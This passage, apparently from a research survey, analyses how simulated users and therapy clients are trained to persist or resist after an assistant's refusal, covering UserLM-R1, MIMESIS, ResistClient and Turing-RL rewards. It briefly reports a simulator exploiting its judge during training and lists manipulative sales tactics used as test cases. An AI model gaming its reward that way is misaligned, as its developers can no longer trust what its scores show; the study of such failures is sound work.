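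The reward also doesn't directly depend on whether the customer asks again. A customer who writes "I see" after each refusal, or who repeats the same sentence ten times, contradicts nothing in her brief and could get the full reward.

### Seeing through a sales trick

For UserLM-R1, Zhang and colleagues reward something closer to active resistance. Their assistant, like a telephone salesperson, starts the conversation and wants something from the user. Before each reply, the simulated user reasons privately in five stages:

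1. Work out what the assistant is trying to achieve.
2. Sort out the user's own concerns.
3. Plan the next move.
4. Update the user's levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation.
5. Adjust the tone of the reply.

The updated levels carry over to the next turn, so a customer who catches the assistant in a contradiction can remain suspicious after the subject changes. The instructions also describe when she should hang up.

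After supervised fine-tuning on generated conversations, the model wrote eight replies to each situation, and GRPO compared their scores. A scoring rubric rewards counterattacks and replies that carry out the plan in the model's reasoning, and a format check deducts points for reasoning that is too short.

To test resistance, Zhang and colleagues wrote 20 cases for each of 11 kinds of manipulation, or 220 in total. GPT-4o drafted the conversations and experts corrected them. The kinds are based on real fraud:

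- vague assurances in place of a firm commitment
- a false deadline
- costs hidden in long sentences
- pressure to buy a dearer version
- unwanted extras presented as compulsory
- an agreement with a new condition attached
- wrong personal details, to see if the user corrects them
- a sudden change from a warm tone to a cold one
- an appeal to an invented authority
- abrupt changes of subject or pace
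- delays and repeated questions that wear the user down

In these cases, the assistant manipulates the user but does not refuse a request. The cases therefore test whether the user resists redirection, but reveal little about whether she asks again after a refusal.

In the results, "Rob." stands for robotic tone, not robustness. It measures how much a reply sounds like an assistant, with stilted politeness or excessive formality. Lower scores are better, but a low score doesn't show that the simulated user resisted anything. The measure closest to resistance is strategy. GPT-4o scored it by judging whether the simulator recognised the trap and put the other side on the defensive. Goal progress, which covers initiative and strategy in pursuing the user's aims, comes from 120 ordinary conversations.

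| Simulator | Robotic tone (lower is better) | Strategy | Goal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| The same model, reasoning first | 31.4 | 48.7 | 37.9 |
| With the five-stage reasoning | 27.7 | 53.5 | 38.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19.5 | 56.9 | 39.4 |
| After RL (UserLM-R1-8B) | 14.1 | 60.0 | 46.0 |
| UserLM-R1-32B | 4.5 | 74.5 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not trained as a user | 4.1 | 57.2 | 46.9 |

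For the smaller model, about three quarters of the improvement in tone came from letting it reason before it replied. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with no training in the role, sounded slightly less robotic than the best trained simulator. Tone is therefore poor evidence for the benefits of this training.

Reasoning also accounts for nearly half of the smaller model's gain in strategy. The five-stage instructions added about a fifth, and the two kinds of training together added the remaining 30%. RL contributed more than reasoning to goal progress, adding 6.5 of the 11.8 points gained, compared with 3.7 from reasoning. So a model can notice a trap just by thinking first, but RL did more to make it pursue what the user wanted. These shares depend somewhat on the order in which Zhang and colleagues added the components.

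Training seems to matter more in the larger model. Letting the untrained Qwen3-32B reason first raised its strategy score from 43.0 to 52.9, and the five-stage instructions and training together raised it to 74.5. Zhang and colleagues did not break down that second increase in the same way, but three human evaluators compared the finished model with a version without RL. RL helped in the manipulation cases, where they preferred the finished model 67 times and the other version 42 times, but they saw no difference in the remaining 111, about half of the total.

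One example shows what RL may add to reasoning. An assistant offers a service for 99 yuan instead of 999, claims only two places are left and sets a deadline of midnight. DeepSeek-R1 notes in its private reasoning that the sales pitch is obvious, but accepts because 99 yuan is little to lose. UserLM-R1-32B asks if the offer is a scam. The criterion that rewards replies consistent with the reasoning discourages a simulator from spotting a trick and then ignoring it, although one example cannot show that this criterion caused the different responses.

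Zhang and colleagues count DeepSeek-R1's reply as a failure, but many real customers would reason the same way. Fraudsters use false deadlines because some people fall for them. A simulator that detects all 11 kinds of manipulation is a useful opponent for a sales assistant but a poor model of the public. The strategy measure can't reveal this problem because it gives credit for almost the same counterattacks as the reward.

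Results from ordinary conversations give some further reason for doubt. Human evaluators preferred DeepSeek-R1 to UserLM-R1-32B slightly more often than the reverse (48 to 44, with 28 ties). In the manipulation cases, they preferred UserLM-R1-32B by 168 to 42. The training evidently made the model better at resisting pressure without improving how it simulates users in general.

The trained simulators also score poorly on interaction performance, which combines identifying the problem, keeping the conversation efficient and hanging up at the right time. RL raised the smaller model's score by only 0.7 points, to 32.7, and the larger trained model reached 46.1, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.8. The measure does not isolate the decision to hang up, but the scores are consistent with the concern that a simulator rewarded for fighting back learns little about when to end the call.

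### Asking again at the right moment

The simulator in *MIMESIS* comes closest to direct training in persistence after a refusal. Its developers took 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. A language model searched these conversations for uncooperative behaviour and grouped what it found into 13 kinds:

| Type of difficulty | Behaviours |
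|---|---|
| Pressing the assistant | Asking again for something after an explanation that it is unavailable; impatient complaints without a usable correction; belittling or entitled language; blaming the assistant for not guessing what the user left out |
| Changing the task | Adding requirements after progress; adding restrictions that rule out the proposed solution; packing too much into one request; switching to another goal; contradicting an earlier statement |
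| Holding back | Judging the answer by a standard the user never stated; declining to answer a question fully |
| Misleading or leaving | Presenting a false claim as fact; dropping the matter before settling it |

Asking again after an explanation is persistence in the strict sense, and the definition requires the assistant to have turned the user down first. Some of the other behaviours are unrelated to persistence, and dropping the matter is its opposite. The most common behaviour was judging by an unstated standard, which made up 41% of all recorded instances. These proportions describe only this collection and did not determine how often each behaviour occurred in training.

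For training, the simulator received a customer-service case with a customer record and a shop's policies, along with one of the 13 behaviours. In a third of the cases it received no special behaviour and was supposed to cooperate. It then exchanged up to eight messages with a fixed support assistant. GPT-5.5 scored the whole conversation on whether the behaviour occurred ($e$), whether it came at a fitting moment ($p$), how natural it was ($n$) and how well it fitted the facts of the case ($c$). The reward is

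$$r = \frac{2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c}{5.0},$$

and it drops by half if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of acting it out, for example by announcing that it will now play a frustrated customer.

A set of invented scores illustrates this for the customer with the kettle. Her assigned behaviour is to ask again after the assistant explains that she can't have a refund.

| What she does | $e$ | $p$ | $n$ | $c$ | Reward |
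|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears the explanation, then asks for the refund again in a plausible way | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Does the same, but announces that she is playing a stubborn customer | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Demands the refund repeatedly before the assistant has explained anything | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Asks again after the explanation, in a wildly exaggerated speech | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
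| Accepts the voucher in a perfectly natural message | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

The weight on timing improves on a plain persistence score because the simulator can't earn full marks by being difficult from the start. The weight on naturalness is much smaller, so an exaggerated speech still earns 0.80, far more than a believable reply in which the customer gives in. That is partly intentional, since the customer was supposed to ask again. But if most of the replies in a group are exaggerated and the others give in, GRPO will make the exaggerated ones more likely.

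Training raised the larger *MIMESIS* model's average reward on new cases from 0.647 to 0.875. This model has 9 billion parameters. Its scores rose by 0.32 for showing the assigned behaviour and by 0.36 for timing, but by no more than 0.10 for naturalness. Before training, the model described its behaviour instead of acting it out in 41% of conversations, but this almost disappeared within 50 steps.

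The simulator also remained cooperative when it had no assigned behaviour, scoring at least 0.98, even though training in 13 kinds of difficulty could easily have made it difficult all the time. But the averages combine all the behaviours, so they don't show how well the model learned to ask again after a refusal.

Because the reward and these tests share a judge's view of what the behaviour should look like, comparisons with real users are more informative. The developers trained two otherwise identical simulators, one with the behaviour task and one without it. The task raised the score on an index of similarity to people in customer-service conversations from 73.9 to 80.2 out of 100. It also raised the share of features matching real WildChat conversations from 92.3% to 94.0%. The behaviour task made the simulator somewhat more realistic, but most of the simulator's performance came from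 the rest of its training, which included 21 million examples of human messages and 23 other RL tasks.

The complete simulator reacted to assistants' mistakes much as people did, scoring 92.5 on that part of the index. One group of people compared with another scored 93.5, and Claude Opus 5, prompted to act as a user, scored 60.5. Reacting to a mistake differs from reacting to a refusal, but both require a user who objects instead of quietly going along.

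The simulator is still easy to recognise. In another test, a judge tried to tell simulated conversations from human ones, and was correct about 89% of the time with the *MIMESIS* simulator. That is 38.7 points above chance, though the judge's accuracy was even further from chance with the other simulators tested.

The developers of the *MIMESIS* simulator also used it to train assistants. These assistants scored an average of 29.5 across nine other simulators, compared with 26.1 for assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They scored higher with all nine simulators, but no people took part, so the result shows that they coped better with unfamiliar simulators, not necessarily with customers.

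### The same customer under three rewards

The rewards differ most in what a simulator can do without losing points.

| Reward | What counts as persistence | What can go unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Never departing from the brief | Endless repetition; empty replies; ignoring a good reason to change one's mind |
| Zhang and colleagues | Spotting manipulation, taking the initiative and acting on the plan | Arguing when a person would hang up; being shrewder than most people |
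| *MIMESIS* | Asking again after an explanation, when the brief assigns this behaviour | Exaggeration, if the behaviour and its timing are right; asking again more often than real users do |

In the earlier refund example, where the customer's brief rules out the voucher, a judge of consistency would give 0 to the reply that accepts it and 1 to each of the other three. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −1.73 for accepting and 0.58 for each of the rest, so the mild question now gets the same advantage as the threat. A reward that only checks whether she has given way therefore does not train her to become more insistent, unlike one that measures how insistent she is.

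This protection disappears if the judge also rewards force. Under the rubric for UserLM-R1, a customer who accuses the shop of using the voucher to avoid its obligations could score higher on strategy than one who simply asks for her money. The rubric also includes a criterion for natural speech, which may discourage such accusations, but a clever accusation can sound natural too.

*MIMESIS* avoids some of the difficulty by separating how a simulated user behaves from how often she behaves that way. The brief specifies whether she asks again, and the reward trains the simulator to make her do so convincingly. The straight-line argument is then less of a problem, because a simulator that always follows its brief can still represent a population in which 60% of customers leave. This works only if the designer assigns the behaviours in the right proportions, and the records of real refusals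 do not yet show what those proportions are.

None of these rewards directly compares the simulator's reply to a refusal with what a real person wrote after the same refusal. Some developers therefore add a reward for sounding human. Others first label the kinds of resistance they want, and ResistClient does this for simulated therapy clients.

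## How is resistance trained into simulated therapy clients?

Therapists began to classify resistance decades before anyone simulated it with a language model. Chamberlain and colleagues published a coding scheme for it in 1984. In 1989, Otani defined it as avoiding or reducing the disclosure a counsellor asks for, because disclosing causes discomfort or anxiety. Researchers who simulate therapy clients can start from this work, whereas *MIMESIS* used a language model to search conversations for kinds of difficult behaviour.

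Counselling researchers also treat resistance as a reaction to what the counsellor has just said. In an example from *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a counsellor remarks that a client still finds it hard to let go of negative feelings towards their mother. The client replies that they wouldn't feel this way if she acted more like a normal person. Answering "Maybe it's just her way" would side with the mother and might harden the resistance. Li, Wang and colleagues prefer a reply that recognises the disappointment behind the client's anger.

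In *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) studied how clients reacted to professional counsellors' remarks in 520 text sessions on a Chinese platform. Annotators labelled 753 of 26,134 client messages (2.9%) as negative reactions, such as defending an old belief or changing the subject. The rate was 4.8% after remarks that challenged the client and 2.9% after supportive ones. Clients who had already reacted negatively were more likely to respond to the next challenge by defending their position than by seeing themselves in a new way. A realistic simulated client should therefore resist challenges more often than supportive remarks and may stay wary afterwards, but it should rarely resist openly, even when challenged.

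### Seven ways to react

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, drew on the 1984 scheme for ResistClient, a model trained to play therapy clients. They distinguish five types of resistance and two of cooperation. The replies in this table are invented answers to the same question from a counsellor, "Could you ask your family for help?"

| Reaction | What the client does | Example |
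|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Takes over the conversation or rejects its direction | "No. I'll tell you what we need to talk about." |
| Emotional | Reacts with anger, tears or despair | "Nobody ever helps me! What's the point?" |
| Defensive | Questions the counsellor's competence or method | "Have you ever had a job like mine?" |
| Avoidant | Changes the subject or evades the question | "My sister's just moved house, actually." |
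| Superficially compliant | Agrees without engaging | "Sure, I suppose I could." |
| Non-resistant | Cooperates without taking the initiative | "My sister lives nearby." |
| Facilitative | Engages and explores the problem | "I've never asked. I think I'm afraid she'd say no." |

Each type of resistance has typical triggers. Direct advice tends to provoke controlling resistance, a question about a painful conflict leads to avoidance, and an open invitation to go deeper can produce superficial agreement. Superficial agreement is the hardest to recognise because it may be worded just like cooperation. Liu and colleagues count an agreeable reply as resistant only if it hinders the counsellor's exploration.

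### A client who needs the right reason

*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulator that controls how open the client is to the counsellor's suggestions. It is designed for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons for change. The simulator uses a general model that is prompted and controlled from outside, without training.

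The client at first denies the problem and begins to consider change only when the counsellor mentions the reason to change given in the client's hidden profile. For example, a young football player who drinks will think about stopping only if the counsellor brings up the effect of alcohol on his game. The client starts to plan once the counsellor has also dealt with the beliefs that stand in the way, and the session ends when they have discussed a plan the client would accept.

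Receptivity, on a scale from 1 to 5, affects how the client behaves along the way. Before each reply, the simulator draws an action $a$, such as denying, downplaying, hesitating or giving information, with probability

$$P(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{model}}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{data}}(a).$$

The simulator scores each possible client action by averaging two numbers. The first is a language model's estimate of how well the action suits the conversation. The second is how often clients with the same state and receptivity took that action in a set of reference sessions. The simulator then considers only actions that fit the client's current state. Averaging reduces the model's tendency to comply but doesn't remove it. If clients in the reference sessions deny the problem 40% of the time and the model would never do so, the average is 20%.

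Yang and colleagues compared their simulator with a model that had only the client's profile in its prompt:

| | Profile in the prompt | With states and receptivity | Reference sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average receptivity (1–5) | 4.12 | 3.32 | 3.27 |
| Clients motivated to change by turn 20 | 96% | 69% | 48% |
| Average turns until motivated | 9.8 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| Realism, rated by experts (1–5) | 2.38 | 3.16 | 4.72 |

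The controls brought the simulated clients much closer to those in the reference sessions, although the simulated clients were still persuaded too quickly. The reference sessions are transcripts of YouTube videos in which actors demonstrate good motivational interviewing, although Yang and colleagues call them real. The action frequencies therefore show how actors portray a reluctant client, and a client in a teaching video is probably persuaded more reliably than one in a clinic. None of the clients in these videos returned to an earlier state, so the simulated clients don't either.

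### A client who refuses bad counselling

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, made refusals depend on whether the counsellor follows the method. Their simulator, Evoke-Sim, uses 83 profiles drawn from real smokers' conversations with a counselling chatbot. A program applies fixed rules before the language model writes the client's reply:

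- The client reveals at most one new fact per turn, and none if the counsellor asks for three or more kinds of information at once.
- The client refuses to discuss next steps until they have expressed enough reasons to quit. Repeated premature requests end the session.
- If the counsellor lectures or confronts the client, the client refuses to answer or gives a reason to keep smoking.
- The client leaves if the counsellor hasn't drawn out both a reason to quit and an obstacle within ten client turns, or if arguments against quitting come to dominate.

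The last column below shows how often three simulated counsellors got the client to commit to a next step under these rules. The middle column shows how often they succeeded with an ordinary client who could see the whole profile from the start.

| Counsellor | Ordinary client | Evoke-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| Follows motivational interviewing | 94% | 23% |
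| Also receives information about the client's current stage | 100% | 99% |

The ordinary client is useless for detecting bad counselling, since even a confrontational counsellor nearly always succeeds with it. The 0% is less informative, because Evoke-Sim's rules require it to refuse a confrontational counsellor. Those rules reflect motivational interviewing theory and expert advice, and Zhu and colleagues did not check whether real smokers refuse or leave at the same points. The 99% is also partly circular, because the counsellor in that test used the same information about the client's stage that the simulator used to decide how to respond.

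The rules are better at controlling when the client refuses than what it says. A language model judged that 47% of Evoke-Sim's messages introduced facts missing from the visible part of the profile, compared with 55% of the ordinary client's messages and 7% of messages from people talking to the same counsellor.

Refusals can also depend on what a client believes. In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that simulated clients often go from resisting to complying within a few turns. Their own client, CARS, is a prompted model that checks first whether the topic touches a painful belief, then whether the counsellor's approach confirms that belief. CARS cooperated in more than 70% of its turns when the counsellors were general-purpose chatbots. They attribute this largely to avoidance by the chatbots, which mostly explained things and asked safe questions. Because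 a client like this resists only when provoked, its cooperation can make an evasive counsellor look skilful.

### How ResistClient learned to resist

Liu and colleagues wanted a model that had learned resistance from examples. They started from 1,849 conversations in a collection of real Chinese counselling sessions and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to add resistance. The process had five steps:

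1. DeepSeek summarised each client under five headings: the present problem, long-standing vulnerabilities, recent triggers, what keeps the problem going, and strengths.
2. It looked for remarks by the counsellor that were likely to provoke this particular client, such as direct advice to someone with a strong need for control.
3. It replaced the client's answer to such a remark with a resistant one and adapted up to three of the following turns. Each session has at most one main episode of resistance, and 1,761 of the 1,849 contain some.
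4. It gave every client message one of the seven labels and a short explanation of the client's motive.
5. SFT then trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to produce the label, the reply and the explanation.

For the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model played 300 clients opposite a counselling chatbot and wrote three candidate replies at each turn. Before each reply, it reasoned in three steps about which parts of the profile mattered, what the client was feeling and which reaction to choose. Four professional counsellors scored each step and the reply from 0 to 5, and gave a fifth score for whether the reply matched the chosen reaction.

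Liu and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, then added the score for how well the decision and reply match to each of their individual scores. Suppose the model chooses defensive resistance but writes something friendly. The counsellors give the decision 4, the reply 3 and the match 1, which become 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6. The reward is then 0 for the decision and −0.4 for the reply. GRPO compares these rewards with those of the other candidates, and each reasoning step also gets credit for the rewards of later steps.

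ResistClient learned only from this fixed set of candidates, whereas the *MIMESIS* simulator kept writing new conversations for a judge to score. ResistClient therefore had less opportunity to discover exaggerated behaviour that a judge would overrate, but nobody corrected any new mistakes it began to make during training.

### Better timing

Liu and colleagues tested the timing of resistance by replaying the counsellor's side of 100 conversations from the dataset and having each model write the client's messages. Precision is the share of a model's resistant replies that came where the client in the dataset also resisted, and recall is the share of the dataset's resistant moments that the model reproduced. The counsellors rated how well the replies expressed the intended type of resistance, whether resistance suited the moment, and how good the reasoning was.

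| Simulator | Precision | Recall | Replies that resist | Type (0–2) | Moment (0–2) | Reasoning (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 59.3% | 62.9% | 35.9% | 1.42 | 1.35 | 2.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 52.9% | 57.6% | 36.9% | 1.29 | 1.21 | 2.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, prompted | 34.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 36.5% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.88 |
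| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 63.5% | 73.9% | 39.4% | 1.46 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| ResistClient (after SFT and RL) | 70.4% | 79.0% | 38.0% | 1.63 | 1.58 | 2.61 |

These figures imply that about 34% of client messages in the dataset show resistance, because precision times the share of replies that resist must equal recall times the dataset's rate of resistance. A simulator that resisted at random would therefore have a precision of about 34%, so DeepSeek-R1-8B's timing was barely better than chance.

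None of the prompted models resisted too rarely overall, and the two small ones resisted too often. When the prompt describes the types of resistance in detail, as it did here, the main problem seems to be resisting at the wrong times rather than complying too much. SFT raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score from 41.7 to 68.3, about four fifths of the total improvement, and RL raised it further to 74.4.

Liu and colleagues do not describe a separate test set, so some of the 100 conversations may have been in the training data. That would favour the two trained models over the prompted ones.

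They also compared complete sessions, with the same chatbot as counsellor. ResistClient cooperated in 60.8% of its replies, and their version of Yang and colleagues' simulator, restricted to receptivity levels 1 to 3, cooperated in 62.3%. The counsellors still rated ResistClient more realistic (2.39 against 2.01 out of 3), apparently because its resistance was more varied. They rated the older simulator slightly more faithful to the client's profile (1.83 against 1.75 out of 2).

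### What agreement with the labels proves

To check DeepSeek's labels, the counsellors labelled every client message in 100 conversations without seeing its answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was only 0.58. DeepSeek often mistook ordinary cooperation for superficial compliance. After Liu and colleagues clarified the definition and added examples, kappa rose to 0.72, close to the 0.77 among the counsellors.

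This agreement shows that trained counsellors can recognise the types of resistance in the rewritten conversations, but not that a real client would have resisted at those points. The rewriting replaced each client's recorded answer to the counsellor's remark. ResistClient's precision and recall therefore measure how well it predicts where DeepSeek would insert resistance.

Liu and colleagues argue that the original records were unrepresentative because curators remove difficult exchanges for privacy and ethical reasons. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much resistance to put back. If superficial compliance makes up the same share of resistance in the test conversations as in the whole dataset (38%), the other four types account for about 21% of client messages. Li, Ma and colleagues found negative reactions in 2.9% of messages from real clients, using categories that don't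 include superficial compliance. The platforms and definitions differ, but a sevenfold gap is hard to explain by definitions alone. Still, 239 of the 419 sessions in Li, Ma and colleagues' data (57%) contained at least one negative reaction, so real clients may resist in many sessions, but only briefly.

The mix of resistance types is also weak evidence that the dataset is realistic. DeepSeek chose the type for each rewritten reply, so the proportions may only reflect how the model tends to portray Chinese clients. Only 116 of 3,355 instances of resistance are controlling, which Liu and colleagues attribute to politeness and respect for authority in Chinese counselling and take as support for the dataset's realism.

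The expert ratings are more independent of DeepSeek's labels, but they are not independent of the training, because the same four counsellors checked the labels, scored the candidates for RL and rated the finished model. Their higher ratings after RL show that the model learned to meet their standards. Other counsellors might disagree, and real clients might find the model less realistic.

### Resisting a counsellor and pressing a chatbot

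A counsellor usually wants something from the client, such as an honest answer or a change of habit, and a resistant client declines. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user is the one who wants something. Therapy simulators therefore learn to turn down what the other party suggests, but not necessarily to repeat a request that was refused. ResistClient's triggers for resistance don't include a counsellor refusing a client's request. Therapy clients also have an appointment and a relationship with the counsellor, which may keep them in a conversation that a chatbot user would abandon.

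Counselling and chatbot conversations are most alike when the chatbot redirects the user. In one published conversation, ResistClient plays a woman exhausted by work. When the counsellor suggests that she ask others for help, she replies that the counsellor may not understand her situation, because she was brought up to be strong. A chatbot user could decline a helpline in much the same way. The client opens up again when the counsellor praises how responsibly she copes.

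Later the counsellor suggests talking to the people who cause her stress, and she answers that she would rather know how to reduce the pressure itself. ResistClient labels this as avoidant resistance, but she is also returning to what she came for, which would count as persistence if she were a customer asking for a refund.

Calling a client's response "resistance" implies that the counsellor's suggestion was the better one, and the theory behind the term attributes resistance to the client's anxiety. Neither has to be true when a user rejects a chatbot's suggestion, as with the man who felt patronised by advice to see a doctor. A simulator that attributes every objection to inner conflict would leave out practical reasons like his, and an assistant trained with it might learn to soothe users when it should correct itself.

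Superficial compliance would be useful to add to tests of how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Someone may write "OK, I'll call them" just to drop the subject. The scripted user in the audit by Nepal and colleagues always declined openly, so the audit could not show whether a chatbot notices when a user agrees without meaning it.

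## Why does trained resistance turn into exaggerated hostility, and what prevents it?

A simulated customer trained to press for a refund may threaten, sneer and accuse where most people would just ask again. One cause is a score that favours the most forceful reply in a group. Another is the way the language model already portrays difficult people, which can distort a simulation even without further training.

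### When a mood replaces the request

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) define a caricature as a simulation that exaggerates whatever sets a persona apart, beyond what a meaningful response to the topic requires. In one example, they had GPT-4 write about computers and electronics. It stayed on the topic when simulating "a person", but wrote mostly about identity when simulating a nonbinary person. Most of their personas are demographic groups, but they also count temporary states such as emotions as part of a persona, so the idea applies to an angry customer too.

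To check whether a simulated customer who is angry about a kettle has become a caricature, a developer would need three sets of messages from the same model:

- an ordinary customer asking for the refund
- an angry customer with no particular subject
- the angry customer asking for the refund

A classifier tries to tell the angry customer's refund messages from the ordinary customer's. If it can't, the anger has had no visible effect. If it can, the method finds the words that best separate ordinary refund messages from general anger and uses them to build an axis between the two. A message's position on this axis depends on its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $x$ is the average position of a set of messages, the exaggeration score is

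$$E = \frac{x_{\text{angry, refund}} - x_{\text{refund}}}{x_{\text{angry}} - x_{\text{refund}}}.$$

When $E$ is 0, the angry customer writes as much about the refund as anyone else does, and when it is 1, her messages read like general anger with no particular subject. In an invented example, ordinary refund messages are at −0.2, general anger is at 0.4 and the angry customer is at 0.25. This gives $E = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75$, so her anger has largely replaced her request.

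All three sets come from the same model, so the score measures only whether the mood has displaced the subject, not whether real customers are that angry. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature on general, uncontroversial topics. If this also holds for moods, a brief that only describes "a frustrated customer" is riskier than one about a leaking kettle and an unanswered email, because the model has little to write about except the frustration.

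### Anger, impatience and persistence

Developers who want a difficult simulated user often ask for an angry one. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *ECom-Bench*, a customer service benchmark for home appliances and furniture with simulated customers based on real conversations. For 20 tasks, they varied whether the customer was calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. The table shows how often a GPT-4o agent completed the task in a single run.

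| Simulated customer | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and clear | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Impatient and clear | 48.1% | 46.6% |
| Patient and vague | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Impatient and vague | 45.0% | 40.0% |

Across the four comparisons for each trait, anger lowered the success rate by an average of about 2.5 percentage points, impatience by 6 and vagueness by 8. The ranking is tentative, because the researchers chose tasks on which the customer's character mattered and gave no margins of error. With three runs per task, the 3.3-point difference in the first row would amount to two conversations out of 60.

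According to Wang, Peng and colleagues, impatient customers left before they had given the agent the information it needed, so they made the test harder by persisting less. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant will hold its position through six requests therefore needs a patient customer, who doesn't have to be angry. The scripted user in the audit by Nepal and colleagues never became angrier, yet several chatbots usually stopped recommending outside help after the first polite refusal.

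Hostility also seems to be rare among real users, though simulators can show too little of it as well as too much. In one study of conversations during a game, 3.2% of 154 human utterances were hostile or frustrated, compared with 0.1% of simulated ones. The human figure represents only about five utterances, too few for a reliable rate. A developer who notices such a shortfall and rewards hostility could easily produce a simulator that is hostile in a third of its messages, a much larger error than the original shortfall.

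### Anger on a trigger

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) separate the simulated user's goal from its mood. They start with a cooperative user and add one of four difficult behaviours: asking for unavailable services, going off topic, becoming impatient, or sending incomplete messages.

The cooperative part makes sure the agent gets the whole goal. A program splits the goal into pieces of information and tracks which ones the user has conveyed. If the user tries to leave early, the program makes sure the remaining pieces are delivered first. Another check keeps the conversation open while the agent still has something to do or needs the user's confirmation. A language model then checks the finished conversation, and the software reruns it if any part of the goal is missing.

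The user can become impatient when the agent says it has failed or cannot do something, or when the agent takes too long. The program recognises a delay when the user has supplied all the necessary information and the agent still hasn't finished. The impatient user reacts with abuse, a threat or a demand to hurry up, chosen at random. Each event raises the chance of an outburst, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.

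A rule of this kind can quickly produce hostility. Suppose the chance of an outburst is 20% after the first refusal, 40% after the second and 60% after the third. A customer stays calm through all three with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.19$, so 81% of customers become abusive, threatening or insistent. If the three reactions are equally likely, about 54% become abusive or make a threat. No customer who has had an outburst can calm down, even if the next reply solves the problem.

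Research on customer behaviour and on anger inspired these rules, but a designer would still need data on chatbot users to set the rates. The arrangement is most useful for stress tests, because the simulated user delivers the whole goal and a developer can therefore tell whether an agent coped badly with an angry customer or lacked information. The goal tracking doesn't guarantee that the anger is realistic.

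Asking for unavailable services comes closer to persistence after a refusal. The simulator adds three requests that the agent's software can't carry out, such as a window seat on a train when the booking system has no seat selection. The agent should decline them. Every agent that Shim and colleagues tested completed fewer tasks under this condition, even though the simulated user wasn't told to become angry.

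### Why a score can favour hostility

A judge can recognise a threat from a single message. To recognise persistence, it has to identify what the user originally wanted and what the assistant refused, then check whether the new message still pursues the same goal. A vague instruction to reward "resistance" therefore probably favours hostility, which is easier to detect. Rewarding counterattacks, as UserLM-R1 does, adds to the risk, and GRPO has no built-in point at which a response counts as forceful enough.

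This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of the studies discussed here measured how a simulator's hostility changed during persistence training. Some show models becoming confrontational without such training, and others show simulators exploiting a score in other ways.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the former. A user asked an assistant whether people had lost touch with one another because of technology or just because life got in the way. The assistant answered in general terms about priorities and values. The real user agreed and added that technology companies might be to blame. GPT-5, imitating this user, called the answer "a non-answer" and demanded that the assistant choose one of the two explanations and offer two concrete fixes. Two other prompted models also complained that the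 assistant had not answered.

The prompted models held to the original question after an evasive reply, as a persistent user is supposed to, but in this case persistence was the wrong prediction. Although one example can't show how often models make this mistake, it shows that a simulator can be too compliant in one conversation and too combative in another.

### Comparing each reply with a real one

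To make simulated replies more realistic, Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed Turing-RL. For each training example, a large language model acts as the judge. It sees some of a user's past messages, the current conversation and two possible next messages, one by the real user and one by the simulator. It doesn't know which is which. Its rating, converted to a fixed order, runs from 1 (the real message is definitely the human one) to 7 (the simulated message is definitely the human one), with 4 for a tie. If the rating is $s$, the reward is

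$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

A tie earns 0.5. Ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67, so the simulator gains nothing by seeming much more human than the person it imitates. The researchers added this cap because the simulator had begun to exploit the judge this way in preliminary runs.

The cap changes which replies GRPO reinforces. Suppose that four replies to the same message get ratings of 4, 5, 6 and 7:

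| Rating | Advantage without the cap | Advantage with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.34 | −1.73 |
| 5 | −0.45 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 1.34 | 0.58 |

The cap keeps training from pushing hardest towards the most extreme reply. Three of the four replies now score equally well, and if all four reach 5, this score no longer pushes training in any direction. A persistence score could be capped similarly, for example by giving full marks to any reply that clearly asks for the refund again.

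Of the three judging prompts in the appendix, only the one used for this comparison, the "Turing distinguishability judge", warns against unwarranted hostility. Under the heading "Unsupported adversarial reframing", it instructs the judge to penalise replies that attack a claim nobody made. Its examples include stacked sarcastic questions that don't follow from the conversation, unsupported accusations and invented motives. The prompt for judging how similar a reply is to the real one penalises flattering openings instead. The prompt for judging how specific a reply is to the user and the conversation mentions caricature but isn't used in training.

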